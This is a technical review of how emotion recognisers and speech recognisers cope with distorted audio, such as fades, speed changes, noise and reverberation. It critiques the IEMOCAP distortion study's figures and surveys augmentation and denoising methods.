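Loudness affects the emotion people hear, though listeners' answers about the fades could suggest that it hardly matters. In Ilie and Thompson's experiment, people judged loud speech as more pleasant, more energetic and more tense than soft speech. *Psychoacoustic cues to emotion in speech prosody and music* includes loudness and speech rate among seven features that together predict a significant part of listeners' second-by-second ratings of natural speech. The fades in the IEMOCAP distortion study were probably too slight for most people to notice, so their perception-retaining label doesn't carry over to stronger fades.

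Even a strong fade doesn't sound much like someone speaking more softly, because people who raise or lower their voice also change its quality, for example by sounding tense or breathy. Yanushevskaya, Gobl and Ní Chasaide (2013), in *Voice quality in affect cueing*, point out that these qualities normally come with differences in loudness. Turning down a recording changes only the loudness, so an angry shout played quietly still sounds like a shout, but further away.

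For fillers, the long pauses may matter more than the "um". In the IEMOCAP distortion study, 10% of clips changed when the filler had long pauses around it, against 6% without them. That is about 27 clips against 16, which is suggestive but could be chance. *Ascribing emotions depending on pause length in native and foreign language speech* (Tisljar-Szabo and Pleh, 2014) varied only the length of silent pauses, and listeners heard speech with longer pauses as sadder and more frightened. This makes it more likely that the difference between the two kinds of filler is real. An "um" can also make a speaker sound unsure, which neither activation nor valence captures well, so the two scales may miss part of a filler's effect.

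The low figures for background noise are harder to reconcile with other research. Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues had 26 people identify the emotion in recordings of actors speaking a nonsense sentence, with ten emotions to choose from. They were right 45% of the time on clean speech and 28 to 37% of the time in steady noise slightly louder than the voice, depending on the type of noise. Pink noise, which has more of its energy at low frequencies than white noise, reduced accuracy the most. When the speech was clean, people answered "sadness" about as often as sad clips occurred, but in the loudest pink noise they chose it about 1.7 times that often.

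Some of the contrast comes from the noise, since steady noise covers a voice more completely than a door creak does. The task probably matters too. Jaiswal and Mower Provost's workers heard the clean clip alongside the noisy one and understood the words in both, so they could work out that the emotion was the same even if the noisy clip alone would have left them unsure. Outside an experiment, people who hear a noisy or slowed voice have no clean copy to compare it with. If the paired design makes listeners more likely to answer "same", the true shares of clips whose perceived emotion changed would be higher than the published ones for every distortion, including those in the perception-retaining group. Jaiswal and Mower Provost could have checked this by having one group of workers rate only the altered clips and another rate only the originals.

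## How emotion recognisers respond to the distortions

Listeners heard the same emotion in at least about 95% of clips after a fade, a dropped word, a dropped sound or a brief speed-up. A good emotion recogniser should therefore perform nearly as well on those clips as on the originals. Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested two recognisers, and neither did. The scores date from 2021 to 2023 and are weak evidence about the best current models, but the pattern of their drops still shows how hard such tests are to interpret.

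### Two recognisers and unseen actors

The first recogniser works on spectrograms with 40 frequency bands. Its convolutional layers detect local patterns, and its recurrent layers process the frames in order, keeping a running summary. The network averages the result over time, and its final layers classify activation or valence as low, mid or high. Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained a separate network for each.

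The second model is the base-sized wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on unlabelled speech. Jaiswal and Mower Provost fine-tuned it on IEMOCAP's emotion labels for at most eight passes through the data.

IEMOCAP has five recording sessions, each with a different pair of actors. Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained each recogniser on three sessions (six actors), used a fourth to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the fifth, whose two actors appeared in none of the other sessions. They rotated the sessions until each had been the test session once, repeated the whole procedure five times, and averaged the UAR.

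### Scores after training on clean speech

This table gives the UAR of both recognisers after training only on the original recordings. Chance is 0.33. The table leaves out the distortions that often changed the emotion people heard, because the original labels may be wrong for those clips.

| Test clips | Spectrogram model, activation | Spectrogram model, valence | wav2vec 2.0, activation | wav2vec 2.0, valence |
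|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Dropped sounds | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Dropped words | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Fade in | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Fade out | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| One stretch at 1.25× | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Reverberation | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Dropped sounds lower the spectrogram model's score by 0.01 to 0.02, dropped words by 0.03, and fades and the sped-up stretch by 0.05 to 0.08. The model's valence score on unaltered clips is only 0.26 above chance, so the fade out, which lowers it by 0.08, removes nearly a third of that margin.

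Reverberation did far more damage, though it changed the emotion people heard about as rarely as a fade did. It lowered the spectrogram model's performance by more than 0.2 on both scales and reduced wav2vec 2.0 to nearly chance level. Jaiswal and Mower Provost suggest that wav2vec 2.0 relies on the structure of continuous speech, which a delayed second copy of the voice disrupts. They varied the room size and the amount of echo but don't say how strong the settings were, so some clips may have had much more echo than a living room.

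Despite its pretraining, wav2vec 2.0's performance dropped more than the spectrogram model's under every distortion, although it started higher and stayed slightly ahead except under reverberation. It may have dropped more because it had learned something about words. Jaiswal and Mower Provost think this helped it on clean speech, but it would also make it more sensitive to missing words.

Some of the published numbers conflict. In the text, Jaiswal and Mower Provost give wav2vec 2.0's clean scores as 0.73 for activation and 0.64 for valence, but the table has 0.70 and 0.63. Using the higher figures increases each of its losses by 0.03 for activation and 0.01 for valence. The text also gives the spectrogram model's average loss from signal distortions as 32%, but its scores in the six distorted rows above are on average 11% below the clean score for activation and 13% below for valence. In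 a further row, for all kinds of distortion and noise combined, wav2vec 2.0's scores are identical to its clean scores, which is almost certainly a copying error.

In the 2021 version, Jaiswal and Mower Provost described the figures as the change in UAR and listed −0.09 for activation after the sped-up stretch. That is a relative change, 0.06 divided by 0.67, so subtracting it from 0.67 gives 0.58 instead of the correct 0.61.

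The first version describes normalising the spectrogram model's input features separately for each speaker, while the revision describes using only the training data's statistics. These methods should give at least slightly different scores, but the clean scores are 0.67 and 0.59 in both versions, so perhaps only the description changed.

### Why a slight fade might cost so much

The listening results rule out changes in perceived emotion as the main cause of the drop in UAR. People heard a change of activation or valence in at most 4% of faded clips. Even if every one of those clips had moved to another class, and the model had always moved with it, the UAR would have dropped by roughly 0.03 at most. The spectrogram model lost 0.05 to 0.08. For dropped words and the sped-up stretch, where people heard a change in about 1% of clips, the drop explained this way would be below 0.01.

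Chance is not a good explanation either. The five rounds cover about 10,000 test clips, which is enough to estimate a UAR near 0.67 to within about a point, so only the losses from dropped sounds are in some doubt.

Splicing could also explain the losses. Speeding up one stretch creates two joins and dropping a word creates one, so the models could be reacting to clicks and jumps. But a fade has no joins, and it caused as large a loss as the sped-up stretch. Splicing may still matter for dropped words and sounds. Their average losses could understate the effect, because clips that contain none of the target words or sounds go through unchanged. If half the clips had no "a", "the" or "and" to remove, the loss on the other half would be about 0.06, the same as for a fade.

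Level normalisation seems more promising. Wav2vec 2.0's normalisation doesn't remove a fade, and neither does the spectrogram model's, which subtracts the same averages from every clip. Loudness is also a strong cue for emotion recognisers. In *Activation vs Valence in Noise* (2026), four of the five features that a simpler recogniser relied on most were measures of signal energy.

The fade seems too small for the change in loudness to explain the six-point drop. A five-second clip loses about 0.9 dB, while the energy in any one band of ordinary speech varies by 10 dB or more from moment to moment. The fade therefore shifts the last frames by less than a tenth of their normal spread, and earlier frames by even less. The unseen actors must also have differed from the training actors by more than the fade, because people speak at different volumes. It would be strange if a model handled that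 difference and then lost six points to the fade. Loudness also mainly signals activation, but the fades hurt valence slightly more than activation.

The editing software may also have caused some of the drop in performance. Only the distorted clips went through it, and it could have changed the file format, clipped loud peaks or applied a stronger fade than 2% a second. The study used more than one tool, so any such damage could differ between distortions. Running the clean clips through the same tools with the distortion strength set to zero would have shown how much of the drop the tools caused, but Jaiswal and Mower Provost report no such control.

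Small datasets probably make all of this worse. With only six actors, a model can learn details of the recordings that have nothing to do with emotion, and any processing could disturb those details. Jaiswal and Mower Provost also tested a large wav2vec 2.0 whose pretraining included noisy speech from several sources. After training on clean IEMOCAP clips, it scored 0.65 and 0.66 for activation on the two fades and 0.68 on dropped words, so it lost less than the base model. How much less is uncertain, because the paper lists its clean scores as 0.70 and 0.63, the same as the base model's, and two different models are unlikely to match on both.

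### Trying distortions until the prediction changes

An average score can hide how easily individual predictions change. Suppose that a distortion turns 12 right answers in 100 wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by six points, but at least 18 predictions have changed. Jaiswal and Mower Provost therefore also wrote a program that looks for a change in each clip:

1. It records the model's prediction for the original clip.
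2. It picks one random variation from each kind of noise and distortion.
3. It applies them one at a time, each at a strength that lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 dB, and checks the prediction after each.
4. If none of them works, it tries again at 5 dB and then at 10 dB.
5. It stops as soon as the prediction changes, which counts as a success, or when it runs out of attempts or options, which counts as a failure.

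The program has access only to the model's outputs. In one setting it tries the kinds of distortion in random order, and in another it starts with information on which kinds harm the model's performance most. Jaiswal and Mower Provost ran it five times on each clip and averaged the results.

In the text, they report that the program succeeded on 35% of clips within five attempts when it could use only perception-retaining changes, and on 48.5% when it could use all of them. Their table has lower figures. These are for the random order:

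| Model and scale | 5 attempts, perception-retaining only | 5 attempts, all | Unlimited attempts, perception-retaining only | Unlimited attempts, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram model, activation | 18% | 29% | 40% | 43% |
| wav2vec 2.0, activation | 11% | 22% | 26% | 41% |
| Spectrogram model, valence | 11% | 11% | 19% | 25% |
| wav2vec 2.0, valence | 5% | 15% | 14% | 20% |

The highest five-attempt success rate in the table is 38%, for a program restricted to reverberation. For general use, none exceeds 33%, even when the program had information on which kinds of distortion did the most damage. The 48.5% must come from somewhere else, perhaps from runs with more attempts. Some success rates also fall as attempts increase, which shouldn't happen because extra attempts can't undo a success. With all distortions allowed, the rate against wav2vec 2.0 on activation is 33% after 15 attempts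 and 28% after 25.

The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Allowing perception-altering changes raised the success rate or left it unchanged in every row above. The 2021 version shows a similar increase, from 22% to 31% with five attempts, if its text identifies the rows correctly, but the caption implies that they are the other way round.

The higher rate overstates how fragile the models are because some of the changed predictions may be correct. If slowing a clip makes an actor sound calmer and the model switches from "mid" to "low", the program records a success, even though a listener would make the same change. Leaving out the doubtful distortions removes 13.5 of every 48.5 successes, or more than a quarter, based on the text's figures.

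However, not all of those were false alarms. Most slowed clips kept their emotion, so a model that changed its answer on one of them was wrong. The 35% is therefore the safer measure, but it probably misses some real failures. To count them, testers would need new listener ratings for each altered clip.

The 35% figure measures how often the program changed the model's prediction, not how often the model was wrong. The program compares each prediction with the model's own earlier one rather than with the label, so correcting a mistake also counts as a success. It also gets several attempts at each clip, which raises the figure. If each distortion alone changed 7% of predictions, and the changes were independent, five attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, of clips.

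The strength scale is another weakness. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 dB makes sense for rain or a creaking door, but a dropped word or a speed change can't be adjusted in decibels. Jaiswal and Mower Provost don't explain how they set the strength of these changes. With five attempts, the program also never gets past the weakest level, because there are more than five kinds of change to try at that level first.

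### Newer recognisers in noise

Emotion recognisers have improved since 2021, though less steadily than one might expect. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) used the same settings to train 43 models with designs from 2009 onwards. Their main English dataset, MSP-Podcast, has about 45,000 training clips of podcast speech. The models chose between anger, happiness, sadness and neutral, so chance is 0.25.

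They then mixed each test clip with city sounds as loud as the voice. None of the models had trained on noisy clips.

| Model | UAR, original clips | UAR, with city noise |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, already trained on emotion ratings | 0.609 | 0.546 |
| HuBERT large | 0.570 | 0.519 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, pretrained on varied and noisy speech | 0.555 | 0.430 |
| CNN14, pretrained on everyday sounds | 0.524 | 0.461 |
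| Recurrent network with hand-designed features from 2009 | 0.469 | 0.337 |

The best model kept about 80% of its margin over chance. In the IEMOCAP distortion study, the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 kept about a third of its margin on activation in the loudest continuous noise. The datasets, noises and emotion labels all differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress. The best model also had an advantage because its training data included an earlier version of MSP-Podcast.

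Across all 43 models, the score in noise was almost uncorrelated with the year of publication (0.05) and the number of parameters (0.03), but strongly correlated with the score on the original clips (0.95). Ten of the models never learned the task and scored exactly at chance on the original clips, probably because the shared settings didn't suit them. These failures exaggerate the 0.95 correlation and make the other two less informative. Settings generally mattered a great deal, and tuning them raised HuBERT large's score from 0.570 to 0.624.

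These tests used only added noise, so they don't show how the newer models would handle a fade or a change of speed. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also checked which properties of a voice could be predicted from the models' internal features. For the best model, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.96 for average pitch, 0.53 for average loudness and 0.24 for variation in pitch. The features closely track average pitch, which resampling shifts, but only weakly capture the rise and fall of the voice, which carries much of the emotion.

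An emotion recogniser could look robust by relying on the words while detecting little emotion in the voice. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave a language model, Llama 2, automatic transcripts of MSP-Podcast without the audio. It scored 0.564, just behind HuBERT large. A fade leaves every word in place, so a recogniser that relied mainly on the words would easily pass a fade test, even if it had misjudged a sarcastic speaker before the fade.

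Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* and concluded that some with high scores may rely on shortcuts such as the sentiment of the text. According to *Method Tests*, audEERING's documentation for the framework, their robustness tests measure how much a model's output changes when the input is altered, for example in volume or treble. A model that gave every clip the same answer would do perfectly on such a test, so they combine it with tests of correctness. They also advise against relying on the pass count alone, because a small change in a threshold can turn a pass into a fail.

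### Recognising the actor instead of the emotion

A recogniser can also use the speaker's identity as a shortcut. In *Beyond Accuracy: What Are Speech Emotion Recognition Models Learning?*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (October 2026) measured how much this shortcut contributes to published scores. Their audit is unrelated to the 2020 language-model paper with the same main title. They rebuilt seven recognisers from five papers and tested each on three collections of acted speech, both with actors who also appeared in the training data, as in many published studies, and with actors new to the model.

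Every recogniser did worse on new actors, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. A convolutional network lost the most, falling from 88.1% to 25.0% on SAVEE, a collection with only four speakers and a chance level of 14.3%. A frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small trained classifier on top lost the least, dropping 6.9 points on EMO-DB, a German collection, and 25.7 on SAVEE.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the falls to models memorising speakers. Memorisation probably explains much of the decline, but their two tests also differ in other ways. Holding out one SAVEE speaker for testing and another for validation leaves only two for training, and any model would do worse with so little variety.

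Distorted copies also inflate the first set of scores. Several of the original papers made pitch-shifted and time-stretched copies of all their clips before splitting them into training and test data, and the audit repeated this, so a model could train on a clip and be tested on a slightly slower copy of it. The recognisers trained with such copies lost 29 to 63 points on new actors, compared with 7 to 31 for those trained without them. The two groups use different designs, so the copies may not account for the whole gap, but a high score on stretched clips means very little if the originals were in the training data.

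The IEMOCAP distortion study avoids the main problem by testing only on actors who are not in its training data. This is one reason its clean scores look low beside the 90% and more that other papers report for acted speech. If the same actors had appeared in both training and test data, its distortion results would be much harder to interpret. Resampling changes the apparent size of a speaker's throat, so a model that had learned to recognise actors might fail on sped-up clips because it could no longer identify the speaker.

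### Whether speech LLMs use the voice at all

Speech LLMs can name an emotion without any training on the task, and they could be tested with the same distortions. *PolySpeech-100* (2026) ran a similar test of speech understanding, playing recordings to four open speech LLMs at 0.8× and 1.2× speed, with the pitch changing too. Speed changes mostly did less harm than noise, although Fun-Audio-Chat lost 8.8% on dialects at 1.2×. The test didn't cover emotion, where steady scores might not mean that a model is robust.

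Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, found the same cause in seven speech LLMs, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and Google's Gemini 3. They used recordings of 51 people, some of whom had a hand in ice-cold water. The speakers read neutral sentences, in which only the voice could reveal pain, and also said their pain ratings aloud.

When the speakers stated a rating, the models distinguished pain from no pain with a balanced accuracy (the same measure as UAR) of 89% to 99.7%. On the neutral sentences, all seven models scored between 48% and 50.2%, where chance is 50%. Most of them labelled almost everything "no pain". Such a model would pass any test that rewards unchanged answers, whether the tester faded the clip, sped it up or lowered its pitch.

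Pain isn't an emotion on the activation and valence scales, and it is hard to hear in a short sentence. A small classifier trained on 88 measurements of the voice reached only 65.7% accuracy, but one that Li and colleagues trained on the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni reached 74.1% on new speakers. Accuracy fell steadily through the deeper layers, where loudness and pitch also became harder to recover. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder started out as Whisper's, which was trained to transcribe speech, a task that requires little information about how something was said.

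The weaker models couldn't tell two clips apart even when the clips differed greatly in loudness or pitch. The stronger ones detected most of the differences but still didn't connect them with pain. When Li and colleagues added the measurements to the prompt as text, accuracy at choosing which of two clips came from a speaker in pain rose by up to 32 points.

Testing speech models on emotion requires at least one distortion that should change the answer. Slowing a clip would work if the tester first confirms that listeners rate the slowed version as calmer. A speech LLM that gives the same answer to both versions would fail this test. A fade alone could not distinguish that model from one that used the voice and correctly ignored the change in volume.

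## Training on distorted speech

Developers can also prepare a model for distortions by training on them. Augmentation adds altered copies of recordings to the training data and keeps the original transcript or label, so the model learns to give the same answer for the original and the altered copy. A transcript stays correct as long as people can still hear the words, but an emotion label may become wrong even then.

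### Three copies at three speeds

The standard recipe for training speech recognisers on distorted speech, called speed perturbation, comes from *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition* (Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, 2015). They resampled every recording to 0.9 and 1.1 times its original speed and trained on both copies and the original. On four collections of 100 to 960 hours, this cut WER by a relative 2 to 7%. The largest drop was on telephone conversations, from 20.7% to 19.3%.

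Much of that gain seems to come from the altered voices. Resampling at these speeds raises the voice by 1.7 semitones or lowers it by 1.8. On the telephone recordings, changing only the tempo with WSOLA brought WER down to 20.3%, while shifting only the frequencies, as if the speaker had a longer or shorter throat, brought it down to 19.9%. Resampling, which does both, brought it down to 19.7% with the same amount of training. The recipe therefore prepares a model for unfamiliar speakers at least as much as for fast talkers. It changes speed by at most 10%, compared with 1.25× to 2× in Speech Robust Bench, and Ko and colleagues tested only on unaltered recordings.

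On a fifth collection, with 5,500 hours of speech, WER fell only from 30.8% to 30.7%. Ko and colleagues suspect the gain was small because the training data already included copies with simulated echo, though the collection's size may also have mattered.

Speed perturbation is still common for small datasets, though newer methods can work better. *Error Rate is Not Enough* (2026), which studies languages with little recorded speech, applies it to 30% of recordings. In *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026), a small Whisper model trained with the three-speed recipe had an error rate of 13.4% on speech that switches between languages. Replacing the extra speeds with 300 hours of synthetic speech lowered the error rate to 12.6%, probably because the synthetic data contained hundreds of new voices.

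### Masking the spectrogram

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, altered the spectrogram instead of the audio. Their method has three operations:

- Time masking blanks out up to 100 consecutive frames, about a second of speech at the usual 10 milliseconds per frame.
- Frequency masking blanks out up to 27 neighbouring bands out of 80.
- Time warping moves a random point in the recording by up to 80 frames, which squeezes the speech on one side and stretches it on the other.

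The program chooses the masks' positions and widths at random, so the network rarely trains on the same version of a recording twice. Without a separate language model, the WER of Park and colleagues' largest network on the harder LibriSpeech test set fell from 12.9% to 7.7% with two masks of each kind.

Time warping contributed almost nothing to SpecAugment's results. When the researchers removed it from a smaller network's training, WER rose from 10.0% to 10.1%, while removing either kind of mask raised it to about 11%. They recommend dropping warping first if computing time is short. SpecAugment's success is therefore weak evidence that it helps a model handle changes of pace.

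The table matches each operation to the distortion it most resembles, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Training operation | Prepares a model for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at 0.9× and 1.1× | Slightly faster or slower speech, new voices | Larger changes, uneven pace |
| Time masking | Words lost in a gap or covered by a noise | Clean cuts that leave no gap |
| Frequency masking | Muffled speech, poor phone lines | Anything to do with timing |
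| Simulated rooms and noise | Echo, distance, background sound | Hesitation, casual pronunciation |

None of these covers an inserted "um". Time masking can also hide a whole word that the transcript still contains. The model then scores better in training if it writes a word it couldn't hear, as Srinivasan and colleagues' recogniser did with silenced nouns. Park and colleagues tested their models on intact recordings, so their results can't show whether masking also encourages models to make up words.

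According to *Wav2Aug* (Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli, 2026), SpecAugment was still the dominant augmentation policy in late 2026. The paper compares nine operations on the raw wave by training recognisers with each one alone. Added noise helped most, followed by removing frequency bands, silencing short stretches and changing the speed by 10%. Plain volume changes came eighth, which makes sense if the front end already removes most of a constant gain.

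Masks designed for sentences can be too severe for single words. One standard SpecAugment setting raised the error rate on short spoken commands from 4.1% to 5.1%, perhaps because a one-second mask can cover an entire command.

### What current recognisers train on

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) first trained Whisper without augmentation, relying on the variety in the training data. It added SpecAugment only for a second large model, trained 2.5 times as long.

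Newer recognisers are trained on far more speech. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes training an encoder on about 40 million hours of audio. The transcripts came from other recognisers. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Tencent's team transcribed each recording with several recognisers, combined their outputs by voting and discarded unreliable results. The team got a better model from a balanced half of the data than from all of it. In a second stage, it raised the share of dialects and of speech recorded in difficult conditions. Masking is still part of pretraining, where the encoder also learned to predict masked stretches of speech.

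A model trained on machine-generated transcripts can learn the tendencies of the recognisers that produced them, such as leaving out "um". Voting among several recognisers removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not those they share. Barański and colleagues found phrases that all seven of their recognisers hallucinated.

Developers still simulate conditions that are expensive to collect. The *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) describes 4,520 hours of synthetic meetings with overlapping speakers and room echo. The software updated the speaker labels and word timings along with the audio.

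### Simulating bad conditions at scale

For *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) started from the model Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and made 2.4 million training clips by altering clean English and Mandarin recordings. They combined eight basic effects, including noise, filtering and overdrive, into seven conditions, such as distant speech or a bad connection. They then combined these conditions into 54 scenarios, such as distant speech with echo in a church. A severity setting from 0 to 1 controls the strength of each effect.

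Two of the eight effects resemble distortions covered earlier. One sets the whole recording to a chosen loudness, which is a constant gain rather than a fade. The other imitates lost packets by replacing several consecutive short frames with silence or a repeat of the previous frame, without changing the total length. The effects don't include tempo changes, fillers or dropped words, so the simulation covers damage to speech between the speaker and the model, but not the way people talk.

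Some results, as WER:

| Test recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Mega-ASR | Mega-ASR with a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, bad connection | 4.16% | 2.59% | 2.72% |
| Real, background noise | 7.51% | 6.33% | 6.12% |
| Real, several problems at once | 3.30% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Real, distant speaker | 2.23% | 2.35% | 2.33% |
| Clean audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 1.62% | 1.78% | 1.63% |
| European Parliament (VoxPopuli) | 6.25% | 7.44% | 6.26% |

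Retraining helped most on bad connections, where errors fell by more than a third. It didn't improve results on distant speech, but there was little room for improvement. The retrained model made about a fifth more errors than the original on the parliamentary speeches. Xie and colleagues therefore added a router, a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model and damaged ones to the retrained model.

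In the last stage of training, a reward compares the model's output with the full original transcript, including any words that a simulated dropout erased, so the model is rewarded for guessing those words correctly. This could have encouraged it to invent content, but a language model that judged the transcripts found less invented content than in Qwen3-ASR's (a score of 11.8 versus 18.7). The difference in missed content was even larger (5.9 versus 14.2).

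### Emotion recognisers trained on distortions

Jaiswal and Mower Provost also retrained their two emotion recognisers with distorted copies of IEMOCAP clips. In the matched tests, the training data included the kind of distortion used in the test. In the mismatched tests, they left that kind out and trained on the others, which is closer to real use. The table gives the gain in UAR over training on clean speech alone, with activation first and valence second.

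| Test clips | Spectrogram model, mismatched | Spectrogram model, matched | wav2vec 2.0, mismatched | wav2vec 2.0, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stretch at 1.25× | +0.02 / +0.01 | +0.03 / +0.03 | +0.01 / 0 | +0.04 / +0.03 |
| Fade in | +0.03 / +0.02 | +0.05 / +0.05 | +0.03 / +0.03 | +0.04 / +0.04 |
| Fade out | +0.01 / +0.03 | +0.03 / +0.06 | +0.01 / +0.02 | +0.03 / +0.05 |
| Dropped words | +0.01 / 0 | +0.03 / +0.03 | +0.02 / 0 | +0.04 / +0.03 |
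| Dropped sounds | +0.04 / +0.02 | +0.06 / +0.04 | +0.06 / +0.01 | +0.08 / +0.04 |
| Reverberation | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.10 / +0.08 | +0.16 / +0.08 | +0.20 / +0.12 |

Matched training recovered between about 40% and all of the performance the spectrogram model had lost to fades and sped-up stretches. Mismatched training recovered less, and several of its gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Scores on reverberant speech improved the most but stayed well below the clean scores, at 0.53 to 0.55 for activation even in the matched tests.

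The gains on dropped sounds are suspiciously large. Retraining raised activation scores on these clips to 0.71 for the spectrogram model and 0.74 for wav2vec 2.0, above the 0.67 and 0.70 that the clean-trained models scored on intact clips. Losing a "t" shouldn't make a clip easier, so the larger training set probably improved the models in general. Jaiswal and Mower Provost give no scores for the retrained models on clean clips, so readers can't separate general improvement from robustness, or check for the kind of loss on clean speech that Mega-ASR had. They also name only sped-up stretches, fades and reverberation as the distortions they rotated in and out of training, so it's unclear what "matched" means for dropped words and sounds.

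Jaiswal and Mower Provost got their highest averages over groups of distortions when they included those that often change the emotion people hear. With these in both training and test data, the spectrogram model scored 0.66 for activation and 0.59 for valence, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 with only perception-retaining changes. They argue that the improvement is illusory because the model has learned to give a slowed or sobbing clip its original label even where listeners hear a different emotion.

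Their listening test suggests that this explains only part of it, since even slowing a whole clip changed the perceived emotion in at most a third of cases. The figures may also have a problem. If the two groups supplied equal numbers of test clips, the perception-altering clips must have scored about 0.72 on activation, better than clean speech, to bring the average up to 0.66.

### Denoising

Jaiswal and Mower Provost also tried cleaning the audio with RNNoise, a small neural network that suppresses background noise. They ran every clip through it, including the clean ones, and trained the spectrogram model as before. They report that performance improved by an average of 23% on mild continuous background noise, declined on the loudest noise, and did not improve significantly for fades or sped-up stretches. They suggest that denoisers are designed to keep speech intelligible and may remove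 sound that carries emotion.

The 23% figure compares using both denoising and augmentation with using neither, so denoising accounts for only part of the difference. For the mildest continuous nature sounds, the model trained on clean speech had an activation score of 0.45. Augmentation with other noises raised it to 0.55, and denoising added another 0.03.

The results for the other noises are unusable. For indoor and human sounds, all 32 clean-trained and mismatched scores are identical with and without denoising, so someone almost certainly copied them from one table to the other.

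The revised paper reports that the denoised model scores 28% lower on fades and sped-up stretches than on clean speech, but its table shows activation at 0.63 to 0.64 against 0.67, only about 5% lower. The 28% drop is for reverberation, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost wrote in the 2021 version. Denoising did raise the clean-trained model's scores on fades and sped-up stretches by 0.02 to 0.05. These clips contain no added noise to remove, so the gain may come from passing all the clips through the same program, which could even out traces left by the editing software.

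### The recommendations against the data

Jaiswal and Mower Provost end with advice on augmenting emotion data. Their evidence supports some of it much better than the rest.

| Advice | Support in their data |
|---|---|
| Add background noise | Good. Across the two models, activation rose by 0.04 to 0.14 even for kinds of noise held out of training |
| Add fades | Fair. The labels hold and scores rise a little, but a 2% fade is too weak to imitate walking away |
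| Drop words or single sounds | Fair. The labels hold, but the training set-up is unclear |
| Speed up at most 25% of a clip | Fair for short stretches. They don't test where the limit lies |
| Keep these clips away from the denoiser | Poor. In matched tests, denoising raised scores on fades and sped-up stretches by 0.01 to 0.03, and clearly hurt only dropped sounds |
| Change whole-clip speed by at most 5% | The caution is justified, but they tested only 25% changes |
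| Add no pauses | Weak. The difference that pauses made to listeners could be chance, and no training run isolates them |
| Add no sobs or laughter | Good. Listeners often heard a different emotion |

The 5% limit conflicts with the standard recipe for training speech recognisers, which changes speed by 10%. The advice on pauses also has a drawback, because people do hesitate, and a model that never trains on pauses may misjudge them. Relabelling the altered clips with the emotion listeners hear would avoid choosing between wrong labels and missing examples. Jaiswal and Mower Provost already had new ratings for the clips that sounded different, and could have trained on them.

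### Learning to ignore too much

A model that learns to ignore tempo may lose a cue it needs, so some researchers limit speed augmentation. *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting illness from speech, varies the speed of training clips by up to 10%, but by only 5% for a COVID-19 collection in which breathing patterns matter. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) uses SpecAugment instead of speed perturbation for language learners, because rhythm helps to show how proficient a speaker is. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show that larger speed changes do harm.

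The best evidence against the worry that augmentation harms emotion recognition comes from Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli, who fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to recognize emotions in IEMOCAP. The error rate was 25.5% without augmentation and 23.5% with six augmentation operations, including the 10% speed changes. Results varied by one to two points between training runs, so the improvement could be chance, but a large harm looks unlikely.

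Their test used ordinary clips, though, and a model that had lost some of its sensitivity to pace could still score well on them by relying on pitch or wording. Testing on slowed clips that listeners rated calmer would reveal that loss.

The evidence on uncertainty is indirect. Wagner and colleagues' control tokens brought back the fillers that Whisper omits, so the model hadn't lost the information, whereas Li and colleagues found that loudness and pitch fade in the deeper layers of a speech LLM. Neither result isolates augmentation as a cause. But they suggest that it matters which layers of a model are invariant, since a second task can use an early layer that still encodes hesitation even if the transcript omits it.

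### Repairing the speech instead

Developers can also leave the recogniser's habits alone and change the speech to suit them. Most of the work on this concerns dysarthria, a motor speech disorder that makes speech slow and slurred. El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion to Improve ASR on Dysarthric Speech*, convert a recording in four steps:

1. Software finds the syllables from peaks in the strength of the voice and ignores peaks in silence or noise.
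2. It estimates the speaker's rate. Speakers with severe dysarthria produced about two syllables a second, and those without it nearly four.
3. It compresses or stretches the whole utterance to match the pace of an audiobook narrator.
4. Optionally, it replaces each short piece of the voice with the most similar pieces from the narrator.

They trained and tested two recognisers on the converted speech of the Torgo collection, which has eight speakers with dysarthria. Each test speaker was absent from the training data. These are the WERs on sentences:

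| Speech | Recogniser trained from scratch | Fine-tuned Whisper base |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Resynthesised with no other change | 24.8% | 32.4% |
| Typical rhythm | 19.4% | 31.8% |
| Narrator's voice | 18.4% | 34.5% |
| Both | 15.9% | 36.3% |

Conversion halved the first recogniser's errors. Resynthesis alone accounts for more than 6 of the 15 points gained, so rhythm doesn't explain the whole improvement. El Hajal and colleagues also trained this recogniser's language model on all the sentences in the collection, so its scores are better than they would be on new sentences. Whisper got worse with every conversion. El Hajal and colleagues attribute this to its extensive pretraining and to the fine-tuning, which let it adapt to slow speech directly.

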